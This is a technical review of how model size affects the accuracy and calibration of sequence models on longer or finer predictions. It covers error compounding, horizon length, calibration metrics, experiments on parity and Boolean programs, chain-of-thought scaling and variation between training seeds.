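# How Model Size Affects Accuracy and Confidence on Longer and Finer Sequence Predictions

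## Longer and finer predictions, and how accuracy and confidence are scored

A sequence model is a program that predicts an ordered series of items, such as the words of an answer, the digits of a product, the frames of a video, or next month's values in a temperature record. Developers train it on series with a limited range of lengths and levels of detail. Users then ask for longer or more detailed predictions, such as a running sum with 500 terms, or a forecast to four decimals when the training data had two. Accuracy usually drops. The model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own output, sometimes drops too. When it doesn't, nothing in the output shows the user that accuracy has fallen. Many researchers have studied whether larger models do better on these predictions.

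Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and take their own output as input. At each step the model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes how each added token conditions every later choice and cannot be taken back. The model can only write a correction later in the text.

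The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. If a model gives the three tokens of a sequence probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, it gives the sequence a probability of 0.684. Any distribution over sequences can be factored this way, so an autoregressive model can in principle predict long sequences correctly. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) accepts this argument, but only as a claim about what such a model could represent. The argument doesn't establish what happens when a real model, which is slightly wrong, has to continue from its own output.

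A model's size, or parameter count, is the number of weights that training adjusts. "Scale" here also means parameter count, unless data or compute is named. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer built with broadly the same architecture and training recipe. Alibaba's Qwen3 family includes models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3 family has models with 4, 12 and 27 billion.

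### Three ways to leave the training range

Researchers call data out-of-distribution when it differs from the training data, but the term is vague unless they specify how it differs. Long predictions can differ in three ways: their length, the model's own errors, and new content.

Length generalization means solving problems longer than any in training, or than any example in the prompt, though every piece of them may be familiar. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, tested it with strings of nested brackets. They trained small recurrent networks on strings of 88 to 116 symbols until the networks closed every bracket correctly, then gave them strings of about 1,000. Networks trained in the usual way, with an end-of-sequence marker closing each training example, scored 0.60 on bracket closing, while networks trained without the marker scored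 0.86. With deeper nesting and longer strings, the scores were 0.68 and 0.96 respectively. Newman and colleagues suggest that a network that must predict where a sequence ends keeps track of its position, and that past the longest training string, the internal states that encode position fall outside the range the network has learned to handle. A long prediction therefore requires two separate abilities, producing the right content and stopping in the right place, and a model that lacks either will fail a test that demands an exact match.

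A model's own errors can also reduce its accuracy, even well inside the training range. During basic training a language model reads text that people wrote, but in use it reads what it has just produced, including its mistakes. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that models often got the last digit of an answer wrong when they generated the whole number, and that both their accuracy and their confidence on that digit rose when the experimenters supplied the correct earlier digits. One explanation in that work is that a text with an error in it looks like the work of someone who makes errors, so more errors are likely to follow. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call the resulting rise in the error rate self-conditioning.

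New content is the easiest of the three to overlook because it tends to come with greater length. The standard length test for SCAN, a synthetic dataset that translates commands such as "walk left twice" into lists of robot actions, trains models on outputs of up to 22 actions and tests them on longer ones, up to 48. Newman and colleagues point out that commands of the form "walk around left thrice" take 24 actions by themselves, so they never appear in the training set but appear in about 80% of the test set. A model that fails this test may be failing because of length or because it never saw the command pattern in training, and it is impossible to tell which from the score. Newman and colleagues built extra splits with more examples of the pattern for this reason. Finer output raises the same difficulty, since a number with more digits takes more tokens and also has digits in positions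 where the model has rarely seen any.

Many studies test only one of the three. The bracket experiment scores the network's probabilities along a correct string, so the network never has to predict from its own errors. In experiments where a model works through a task turn by turn, errors accumulate as the task gets longer, unless someone edits the history to separate the two effects. A result about "long tasks" may therefore apply less well to other long tasks than the phrase suggests.

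### The arithmetic of length

Sinha and colleagues define three terms needed for most of this work. Step accuracy is the share of individual steps done correctly, whether or not earlier steps were right. Task accuracy is the share of whole sequences completed without an error. Horizon length is the number of steps at which task accuracy falls below a chosen level, usually 50%.

Suppose step accuracy is a constant p, steps succeed or fail independently of one another, and a single error ruins the task. Then task accuracy after T steps is p multiplied by itself T times, p^T. Setting that equal to a success rate s and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

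H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5 this is 0.693 / 0.01005, about 69 steps. For p = 0.999 it is about 693.

| Step accuracy | 50% horizon (steps) | 80% horizon (steps) | Task accuracy after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 0.97 | 23 | 7 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 0.37 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 45 | 0.61 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 0.90 |

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun the argument that longer answers are bound to fail, because a 1% error rate per token leaves a 100-token answer correct only 37% of the time. Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to show that a small gain in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the horizon when accuracy is already high. Raising step accuracy from 0.900 to 0.901 adds less than a tenth of a step to the horizon, while raising it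 from 0.998 to 0.999 doubles the horizon to 693 steps. A test of 100 single steps would barely distinguish a model at 0.99 from one at 0.999, since their expected errors are 1 and 0.1, yet the second model's horizon is ten times as long. Even if larger models are only slightly more accurate per step, their horizons could therefore be much longer.

All of this hangs on the three assumptions, and experiments break each of them.

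The evidence is against the assumptions that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had leading models repeat one operation many times: replacing letters by a rule, adding integers, or multiplying operators from quantum mechanics. If errors were independent, the logarithm of task accuracy would fall linearly as the output grew. It fell faster, and accuracy collapsed around a characteristic length. The researchers rejected independence for every model and task they studied.

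Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found the same misfit and proposed a replacement. Their idea is that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens, pile up over the context, and that a wrong token comes out only once the pile crosses a threshold. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. For q = 2 it reduces to

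accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, an invented value, accuracy is 0.98 at length 50, 0.63 at 100 and 0.22 at 200. A constant step accuracy that also gave 0.63 at length 100 would give 0.80 at 50 and 0.40 at 200. So the threshold model has a plateau and then a drop, and a tester who stops at 50 steps sees almost nothing wrong. Over eight tasks, three models and some 200,000 prompts the full formula fitted well, with one outright failure: Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition. It fitted there too once the prompt dictated a fixed procedure, which suggests that the model had been using different methods for different lengths.

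Some evidence supports a constant step accuracy p, but it is weaker than it looks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four synthetic tasks and found that geometric decay, p^T, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. However, the paper compared it only with a straight line and a sharp threshold. In the same data, mean step accuracy on long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, which is inconsistent with a constant p.

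The assumption that one error ruins everything suits a running sum better than an essay. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that models routinely correct themselves mid-text and that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, while grammar and context almost completely determine the rest. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each carry a 1% risk of error and the others carry none, the answer is right 82% of the time, compared with about once in 23,000 attempts if all 1,000 carry that risk.

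A separate problem arises when the long and short tasks are different tasks. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ranks software tasks by how long a skilled person needs for them and reports the length at which a system succeeds half the time, called its 50% horizon. Toby Ord, a philosopher, proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant failure rate explains how success declines with task length. In that case the 80% horizon, the length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time, should be about a third of the 50% horizon, as in the table above. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. By February 2026 Ord had dropped the constant rate. He concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from an analysis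 by Gus Hamilton, that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds.

That is the reverse of what Hou and colleagues found, but the two results may well not conflict. If a model has a constant step accuracy of 0.99 on half of all tasks and 0.90 on the other half, 37% of runs fail over the first ten steps. Over the next ten, 25% of the survivors fail, then 17%, because runs of the hard tasks tend to fail early and leave mostly easy ones. The pooled failure rate falls even though the rate within each task is constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that a curve of success against length with the usual shape of METR's curves is compatible with a falling, constant or rising failure rate within each task. Repeated runs of the same task help because they show how much tasks differ. In METR's public data, Zhao found no model for which repeated runs demonstrate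 a falling rate. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, they suggest a rising rate, under assumptions that the data cannot check. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Experiments that run one task at several lengths provide safer evidence.

### Scoring confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it computes for its tokens, or by asking it to state a percentage. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right. For example, eight in ten of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 should be correct.

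The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.4. It gets 51 of the first group right (0.85) and 20 of the second (0.5). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Comparing only the overall averages would hide these gaps, since mean confidence is 0.70 and accuracy is 0.71.

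For both the Brier score and log loss, lower is better. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the truth. If the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.9, the log loss is 0.105. It rises to 2.3 at a probability of 0.1 and 6.9 at 0.001.

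Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, explain why ECE should not stand alone. The Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probabilities. ECE is not one, and a useless forecaster can ace it. Take the 100 questions again and replace the model's confidences with a flat 0.71 for every answer:

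| Confidence on the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 answers, 0.4 for 40 | 0.07 | 0.182 | 0.546 |
| 0.71 for every answer | 0.00 | 0.206 | 0.602 |

The flat forecast has perfect ECE but gives no information about which answers to trust. Log loss and the Brier score also have faults. Log loss heavily penalizes a single very low probability, and the Brier score barely changes when the probability given to a rare event is one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred.

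Log loss on ordinary text also doesn't measure how a model performs on long outputs after making its own mistakes, because the model is given the true preceding words at every position. Entropy calibration is one attempt to address this. It compares a model's uncertainty over its own generated text with its log loss on human text.

Longer tasks magnify small calibration errors, just as they magnify small accuracy errors. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.99 per step but it is right only 97% of the time. The gap on one step is two points. Over 50 steps, these multiply out to a confidence of 0.61 and a task accuracy of 0.22. The gap peaks at around 54 steps, then narrows as both numbers approach zero. At 200 steps, confidence is 0.13 and accuracy is 0.002, so the difference is smaller but the ratio is much worse. A low ECE on very long tasks can therefore mean only that the model fails nearly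 all of them and its confidence is low.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can be perfectly calibrated at each step but miscalibrated on the whole task, because the steps depend on one another. Suppose a model gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time and gives each a confidence of exactly 0.9. Multiplying these gives a confidence of 0.35 for the whole task. True task accuracy is 0.9 if every step is wrong in one run out of ten and right in the rest, but zero if every run contains exactly one error at a random step. Lin and colleagues studied traces of four models working as agents (choosing actions and calling tools in a loop) for up to 50 steps. They found that step errors were linked, and that pooling all points of a run could hide overconfidence that appeared only late in it.

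In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents reported their confidence as they worked through long tasks. Halfway through, their mean confidence was 77%, but their eventual success rate was 31%, with an ECE of 0.463. That ECE almost equals the difference between the two averages, which can only happen if the agents were overconfident at nearly every confidence level they reported.

The standard way to correct the bias is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant fitted on held-out data similar to the training data. Ovadia and colleagues found that it gave image classifiers a low ECE on ordinary pictures, but the ECE climbed steeply as the pictures became more distorted. Distortion is not a change of length, but in both cases a calibration figure from inside the training range is poor evidence of calibration outside it.

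### Comparing models of different sizes

The effect of size is easiest to see by comparing models within one family. Models from different families also differ in nearly everything else, including training text, how they split numbers into tokens, architecture, and post-training, which is the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that follow basic text prediction. These differences can obscure the effect of size, as Mittal's results show. On a task where the model follows a hidden chain of nodes with one tool call per hop, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, and Llama-3.3-70B both completed 67% of eight-hop chains, while Qwen2.5-72B, about a ninth of DeepSeek-V3's size, completed 87%. The ranking is uncertain because the scores in that experiment are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about fifteen trials each. Across the six open models, the correlation between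 step accuracy and the logarithm of size was only 0.36. Parameter counts are also not always comparable, because DeepSeek-V3 uses only a fraction of its weights for any one token, whereas the Llama and Qwen models use all of theirs.

Comparing models within a family removes much of this problem, but not all of it. A developer with more computing power usually uses it for both a larger model and more training text, because a large model keeps improving on data that would add little to a small one. The larger model may therefore have been trained on more long documents and more worked arithmetic, in which case part of the apparent effect of size comes from the data. Separating the two effects requires models of several sizes trained on identical text.

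Sinha and colleagues also had at most four model sizes from any one developer, and they declined to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from size. Four sizes can show that horizons lengthen as models grow, but they give little basis for estimating the horizon of a model ten times larger.

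## Maths, parity and program problems beyond the training range

Researchers can use a program to generate as many maths problems as they need, at a chosen difficulty, and train models of many sizes on the same data. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). They found that larger models did better on problems harder than those in training, but only because these models had learned the training problems better. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Anil, Wu and colleagues trained Google models of up to 64 billion parameters on two much simpler tasks and found that size made almost no difference on longer problems. The two results seem to conflict, and both come from models that are now old. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 explain part of the difference.

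### Harder maths problems

The problem generator from Saxton and colleagues (2019) writes plain-text problems in areas such as algebra, arithmetic, calculus, polynomials and probability. Its difficulty setting, s, gives about 10^s different problems. Henighan and colleagues trained on settings 3 to 10. The generator's official extrapolation test uses setting 12 and longer chains of operations, and Henighan and colleagues added test sets at every setting from 1 to 19. The models read and wrote one character at a time, and only the answer characters counted towards the loss.

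Their smallest model had about 12,000 parameters. Each larger one had eight times as many as the one before, up to 403 million, and was both wider and deeper. (The training plan included a 3.2-billion-parameter model as well, but they didn't train it in every domain they studied.) Log loss on the extrapolation problems fell smoothly with size, and they fitted it with

L(N) = 0.28 + (N / 11,000)^−0.16

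where N is the parameter count without the embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors. The formula gives these values for the six sizes:

| Parameters | Fitted loss on harder problems | Typical probability of the correct character |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 1.26 | 0.28 |
| 98,000 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 786,000 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 6.3 million | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 50 million | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 403 million | 0.47 | 0.63 |

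The last column is the geometric mean corresponding to the loss. Each eightfold increase in size removes about 28% of the remaining loss above 0.28, so the absolute gains shrink as size increases.

The formula describes the tested range well but is a poor guide far beyond it. Taken literally, its constant of 0.28 means that increasing model size alone would never bring the loss to zero. A perfect model would have zero loss on these problems, since each has one right answer. In ordinary text, some loss is unavoidable because nobody can know the next word for sure. But when the researchers fitted the same kind of curve to computing power instead of size, the constant was 0.14. They also caution that their largest models had not fully converged.

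More importantly, Henighan and colleagues found that models with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder problems, whether they were large models early in training or small models late in training. For each difficulty setting, they plotted performance against loss on the training problems throughout each model's training, and the curves for different sizes nearly coincided. Larger models extrapolated better because they reached lower training losses. Henighan and colleagues note that earlier work had found the same pattern in language models tested on a different kind of text from their training data, and their own image models behaved similarly.

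This comparison covers only the losses that models of both sizes reached. Only the largest models reached the lowest losses, so there is no way to check whether a small model with the same loss would have matched them. The averages also hide a lot of variation. Loss followed a rough power law in model size on most problem types within the training range, but on only two in the official extrapolation set.

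Henighan and colleagues also left two types of probability problem out of the fit, because every model did poorly on them and their losses would have dominated the trend. On these problems, some larger models had higher accuracy than smaller ones but worse log loss. These larger models must therefore have given the correct answer very low probabilities on the problems they missed, which means they were more confident in their wrong answers than the smaller models were.

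### Parity and Boolean programs

Anil and colleagues chose tasks that a short procedure can solve for inputs of any length. Parity, for example, asks whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. The string 1 0 1 1 contains three, so the answer is "odd". A person can solve it by reading from left to right, remembering only whether the count so far is even or odd, and switching between the two at each 1.

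In Boolean variable assignment, the model reads a short Python program in which every variable is true or false, and gives the value of the variable on the last line. For example, a program might set a to True and b to False, replace a with "a and b", and then negate a. The answer is True. Tracking the current values line by line always gives the correct answer.

Longer problems in these tasks repeat the same kinds of step, so length is not confounded with new content, as it is in the SCAN length test. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on parity, and about 50% on programs if true and false answers are equally common.

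The researchers fine-tuned four sizes of LaMDA, a Google language model already trained on ordinary text, with 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters. Fine-tuning here means further training on the task alone. For parity, the paper's main text gives training lengths of 10 to 21 bits and the appendix gives 3 to 20, but both give test lengths of 3 to 40 bits. For the program task, the researchers trained the models on programs of 3 to 8 operations and tested them on programs of up to 19.

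Accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect within the training lengths. Beyond them, it dropped quickly, and the curves for the different model sizes had much the same shape, even though one model had 260 times as many parameters as another.

To test how much of the procedure the models had learned, Anil and colleagues trained other models on programs with the lines in random order. These models couldn't learn to execute programs, because the answer depends on the order of the lines. They could only learn surface cues, such as which operations tend to produce False. On programs longer than those in training, they did about as well as the models trained on intact programs, so whatever the intact-program models had learned from the correct order didn't help them at those lengths.

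### Counting ones instead of tracking a state

Anil and colleagues think that the models solve parity by counting. Attention lets a transformer average all the bits at once, which yields the number of ones without a left-to-right pass. The model then only has to memorize which answer goes with each number. If no training string has more than 20 ones, the model has not learned the answer for 25.

They tested this by fixing every string at 30 bits and varying only the number of ones. Training strings had 10 to 20 ones, and test strings had 1 to 30. Accuracy was 100% for 10 to 20 ones, but outside that range it was no better than guessing on average. The model had seen every bit position in training, which rules out unfamiliar positions as the cause.

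The average combined accuracy near 100% for some numbers of ones with 0% for others, because the models gave a fixed answer whenever ones or zeros were in a large majority. For example, a model that answers "even" whenever there are more than 20 ones is following a rule unrelated to parity rather than guessing, so it is right at 22 and 24 ones and wrong at 21 and 23.

Programs showed a similar pattern. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a 255-million-parameter model on varied programs of up to 16 lines and tested it on programs of up to 32. Its accuracy depended less on the number of lines than on the longest chain of dependencies leading to the final variable. A 20-line program has a short chain if only three linked lines affect its answer. The model did well on programs with short chains, even when they had more lines than any in training. This is what one would expect of a network that works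 out many dependencies in parallel, a few links at a time, and makes mistakes when the chain is too long.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven theories of what transformers can do, two of which help explain why training would settle on counting. In one, attention weights all earlier tokens equally and returns the fraction that are ones. That fraction is enough for the majority task, which asks whether more than half the bits are ones. Parity requires the network to tell neighbouring fractions apart, and the gap between them shrinks as the string grows, from 0.05 for 20 bits to 0.025 for 40 and less than 0.004 for 256.

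The other theory, by Hahn and Rofin (2024), concerns what training can find. Changing any single bit of a string changes its parity, so all n bits are critical. For majority, the average number of critical bits grows only with the square root of n. Hahn and Rofin show that a network computing a function as sensitive as parity must have weights so finely tuned that small changes ruin the solution, and training has difficulty finding such weights.

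Altabaa and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on strings of 8 to 32 bits and tested them on strings of up to 256. For each task they trained 135 models, covering three model sizes, nine ways of encoding position and five random seeds. They counted a task as solved if at least one model stayed above a threshold at every length. For parity, the threshold works out to 95% accuracy, and no model of any size met it. Majority was solved, as were five others of the 16 tasks they graded this way. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) found the same contrast in a four-layer transformer, which generalized to longer inputs on counting and majority tasks but not on parity tasks.

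However, Altabaa and colleagues report that transformers failed to fit even their training data on parity. This negative result is therefore weaker evidence about extrapolation than the one from Anil and colleagues, whose much larger models had mastered the training lengths.

Size does seem to help models master tasks within the training range. In *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a GPT-style transformer with about 40,000 parameters struggled to learn parity over 8 bits in 10,000 training steps, and wider models learned it over more bits. The experiment did not test beyond the training range. Together with the LaMDA results, it suggests that a larger model can learn parity more easily and still be no better at longer strings.

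### Written steps, and how they depend on size

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take before it produces a token. A scratchpad, also called chain of thought, gets around this limit by having the model write down intermediate results and read them back. Altabaa and colleagues note that, in theory, a transformer that writes enough intermediate tokens can carry out any computation.

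Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models to write the running parity after each bit in a scratchpad before giving the answer. For the input 1 1 0 1, the scratchpad is 1 0 0 1. This method failed on longer strings much as the direct method had, although one would expect it to work at any length because each written bit depends only on the previous written bit and the next input bit.

Newman and colleagues had shown that networks can fail past their training lengths because they learn where sequences end. Position encodings for long distances may also never have been trained. To remove both problems, Anil and colleagues padded the inputs and scratchpads with dummy tokens so that short and long problems had the same total length and the relevant bit was always the same distance away. The padding helped, but large failures remained.

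On strings longer than any in training, the models made mistakes even in early steps that they performed correctly on shorter strings, apparently because they were attending to the wrong part of the input. The researchers therefore trained versions that masked irrelevant tokens. With everything masked except the current input bit and the last bit written to the scratchpad, the models extrapolated perfectly. Irrelevant input bits did more harm than irrelevant scratchpad bits. The models could perform the update at any length, but without the masks they could not find the right bit to apply it to on longer strings.

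Prompting worked much better than fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues gave the 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model a few worked parity problems, written as stories about a coin. In each story, named people either flip the coin or leave it alone, and the solution states after each person whether it shows heads or tails. The steps are numbered in descending order, ending at one. Given examples with only three or four steps, the model wrote out solutions to problems with up to 20 steps, with accuracy well above guessing. The numbers and names may well have helped by marking which step to read next, but the study did not isolate their effect.

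Fine-tuning the model on prompts that included such examples improved its accuracy further, and its error rate per step then stayed roughly constant along the scratchpad. That is the assumption behind the formula p^T. Parity breaks a different assumption of the formula, because two errors cancel out. If a model makes an independent error on a share e of its steps, its final answer is right with probability

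(1 + (1 − 2e)^T) / 2

With e at 1%, this gives 83% accuracy on the final answer after 20 steps and 57% after 100. The chance that every step is right is 82% after 20 steps and 37% after 100. On long strings, accuracy on the final answer therefore overstates how often a model gets every step right.

On program problems, fine-tuning with worked examples in the prompt extrapolated no better than fine-tuning on scratchpads alone. Anil and colleagues suspect that prompting extends a procedure the pretrained model can already follow reasonably well, and that a model that must learn the procedure during fine-tuning falls back on shortcuts. To check this, they rewrote the coin task in an artificial notation that the pretrained model handled badly. Fine-tuning on it again led to poor results on long problems. They call for a more rigorous test.

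Anil and colleagues state that scratchpad prompting improves with size, but they show coin-task results only for the 128-billion-parameter model. The evidence on size comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which tested LaMDA models from 422 million to 137 billion parameters and PaLM, a later Google family, at 8, 62 and 540 billion. One task was a coin problem, and the other asked for the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The examples in the prompt had two steps, and the test problems had two, three or four.

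The models failed on the longer problems of both tasks when the examples showed only answers. With written steps in the examples, accuracy on longer problems rose with model size but stayed below accuracy on two-step problems. Small models failed even on two-step problems, where they only had to repeat the pattern of the examples with new words. Wei and colleagues report that this ability appears at about 100 billion parameters.

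So the experiment does not separate extrapolation from the basic ability to follow the examples, because a model that can't do two steps has no method to extend to four.

For the largest PaLM model, *The eight examples that taught a giant to “show its work”*, a summary of the Wei paper, gives these accuracies:

| Task | Two steps, as in the examples | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 99.4% | 63% |
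| Coin flips | 100% | 90.2% |

If the model handled each word of a name equally well and independently, 99.4% accuracy on two words would imply about 98.8% on four, but it scored 63%. Ordinary errors adding up over more words can explain only a small part of that drop. The rest must have another cause, such as skipping a word or stopping early. Even with 540 billion parameters, the model only partly extended the pattern to problems just twice as long as the examples.

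The two coin experiments also used different methods. Wei and colleagues' examples solve the problem by counting the flips and then checking whether the count is odd. This is the counting shortcut written out in words, and it works up to four flips as long as the model correctly identifies three as odd. Anil and colleagues' prompts updated the coin step by step, which may partly explain why they reached 20 flips.

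When Wei and colleagues tested the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model on maths word problems, the scratchpad's benefit depended on the content of the steps and on writing them before the answer, not just on the extra computation. The model did no better with a row of dots in place of the steps than when it answered directly. Writing the reasoning after the answer didn't help either.

Newer models still need written steps for parity. Altabaa and colleagues gave five current language models from several developers a description of each task and three solved examples, with reasoning switched off. None solved parity at 128 items, and only two of the 17 tasks received a passing grade at that length. A failing grade could mean any accuracy from chance to 94%, so the models may have partly succeeded. These results don't cover models that reason at length before answering, which experiments on running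 sums test more thoroughly.

### Does performance within the training range predict extrapolation?

For maths problems, Henighan and colleagues could predict performance on harder problems from the training loss, whatever the model's size. Anil and colleagues found a case where this fails. They trained the same model on the same parity data with different learning rates (how far each update moves the weights) and batch sizes (how many examples go into an update). The runs ended with about the same loss on strings of the training lengths but very different accuracy on longer ones. Runs with larger learning rates tended to extrapolate best. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Extrapolation by Association* that even the random starting weights can make a large difference.

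The two older studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Henighan and colleagues | Anil and colleagues (fine-tuning) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Many types of generated maths | Parity and Boolean programs |
| Starting point | Untrained models | Models already trained on text |
| Limit in training and in tests | Difficulty 10, tested to 19 | 20 or 21 bits, tested to 40; 8 operations, tested to 19 |
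| Main measure | Log loss and accuracy over many problem types | Accuracy at each length |
| Results within the training range | Better with size | Near-perfect |

The two studies conflict less on the effect of size than their main results suggest. Larger maths models extrapolated better because loss on the training problems kept falling with size. The LaMDA models had all nearly mastered the training lengths, even at 244 million parameters, so larger ones had little room to extrapolate better by improving within the training range. Neither study found that size helps extrapolation once performance within that range is equal.

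Henighan and colleagues and Anil and colleagues disagree about whether loss within the training range is a reliable guide to performance beyond it, probably because they varied different things. Henighan and colleagues used very similar learning rates for all models of a given size, after an initial search, so the models along their curves differed mainly in size and training time. Anil and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the training settings. The link between training loss and extrapolation could hold for one training recipe and break when the recipe changes. Testing this directly would require varying size and recipe together on the same task.

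Performance beyond the training range also depends on the task. Counting ones and tracking the parity give identical answers on every string in the training range, so the loss on those strings cannot be used to tell which method a model has learned. Small details of training can determine which one it learns. Shortcuts that always give the right answer within the training range may be rarer across a broad mix of maths problems.

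The measures add to the contrast between maths and parity. Log loss shows gradual progress on maths problems, because a long numerical answer with most of its digits right scores better than one with few. A parity answer is a single bit, so a model could get much better at counting ones and still show no gain in accuracy until its counts were exact.

Cai and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM, a language model with 360 million parameters, to add numbers written in reverse and to find the shortest path through a maze. They started from copies of the model saved between 160,000 and 2.56 million steps into its original training on text and code. The copies were all the same size, but those with more original training did better on longer problems after fine-tuning. This fits the finding of Henighan and colleagues that what a model has learned matters more than its size, although Henighan's group measured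 learning by the loss on the task itself.

It fits less well with the early trials of Anil and colleagues, in which models starting from random weights often did about as well as pretrained ones, both within the training lengths and beyond them. Parity may benefit less from pretraining on text than addition and mazes do.

Cai and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on related tasks of different lengths. Models trained only on reverse addition of numbers of up to 16 digits failed on longer numbers. Models that also learned two parts of the calculation on numbers of up to 32 digits (digit sums without carrying, and the positions of the carries) could often add numbers of up to 32 digits. Training on an unrelated task at 32 digits, copying the first number, did not help, so exposure to longer inputs was not enough.

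Larger language models usually train on more text, which may include long examples of related tasks. Any improvement from those examples could be mistaken for an effect of model size. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, related tasks helped only up to the length of their longest examples, and accuracy stayed low on numbers with more than 32 digits.

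## Differences between training runs of the same size

A graph of extrapolation against model size usually has one trained model at each size. But training depends partly on chance, because a number called the seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. If two runs of the same size can extrapolate very differently, a rising curve may be due as much to chance as to size.

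Models trained from different random seeds perform similarly within the training range but can differ much more beyond it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained 300-million-parameter language models from five seeds, and their losses had a standard deviation of only 0.008. In the addition experiments of Cai and colleagues, accuracy beyond the training range, at 17 to 32 digits, varied considerably between five seeds. It also rose and fell during a run, so the result can also depend on when training stops.

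### Successful and failing runs

Five seeds are too few to show what the variation looks like. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, on two tasks:

| | Counting | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | Every number from one given number to another | The sum of two numbers, last digit first |
| Longest training example | 30 | 35 |
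| Test length | 60 | 40 |
| Seeds per size | 250 | 200 |
| Widths tried | 64 to 1,024, with 4 layers | 64 to 768, with 6 layers |
| Depths tried | 1 to 8 layers, at width 512 | 1 to 12 layers, at width 512 |

Width is the number of values the model uses to represent each token. These models have from about 0.2 million to 50 million parameters, by the usual estimate of 12 × width² weights per layer.

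At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one with high accuracy at the test length and one with low accuracy, with few in between. The smallest addition models all failed. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, or at a width of 128, but at first they were a minority. As the models grew further, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs rose gradually. At the largest sizes, the failing group disappeared on counting but remained on addition.

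An invented example shows what this does to a scaling curve. Suppose that failed runs score 0%, and that larger models succeed more often and score higher when they do:

| Size | Chance of success | Accuracy of a successful run | Mean of all runs | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (smallest) | 0.1 | 60% | 6% | 0% |
| B | 0.3 | 70% | 21% | 0% |
| C | 0.6 | 80% | 48% | 80% |
| D (largest) | 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

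The mean at size C is 48%, but no run of that size scores close to that. If a researcher trains one model per size and the runs fail at A and B but succeed at C and D, the scores are 0, 0, 80 and 90%, which looks like an ability that appears suddenly at size C. If all four runs succeed, the scores are 60, 70, 80 and 90%, which form a smooth line. About 71% of such one-run curves contain a single jump from failure to success, but the size at which it occurs varies. In another 25%, a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded. Averaging five runs per size doesn't help much, because the standard error at size C would still be about 18 points.

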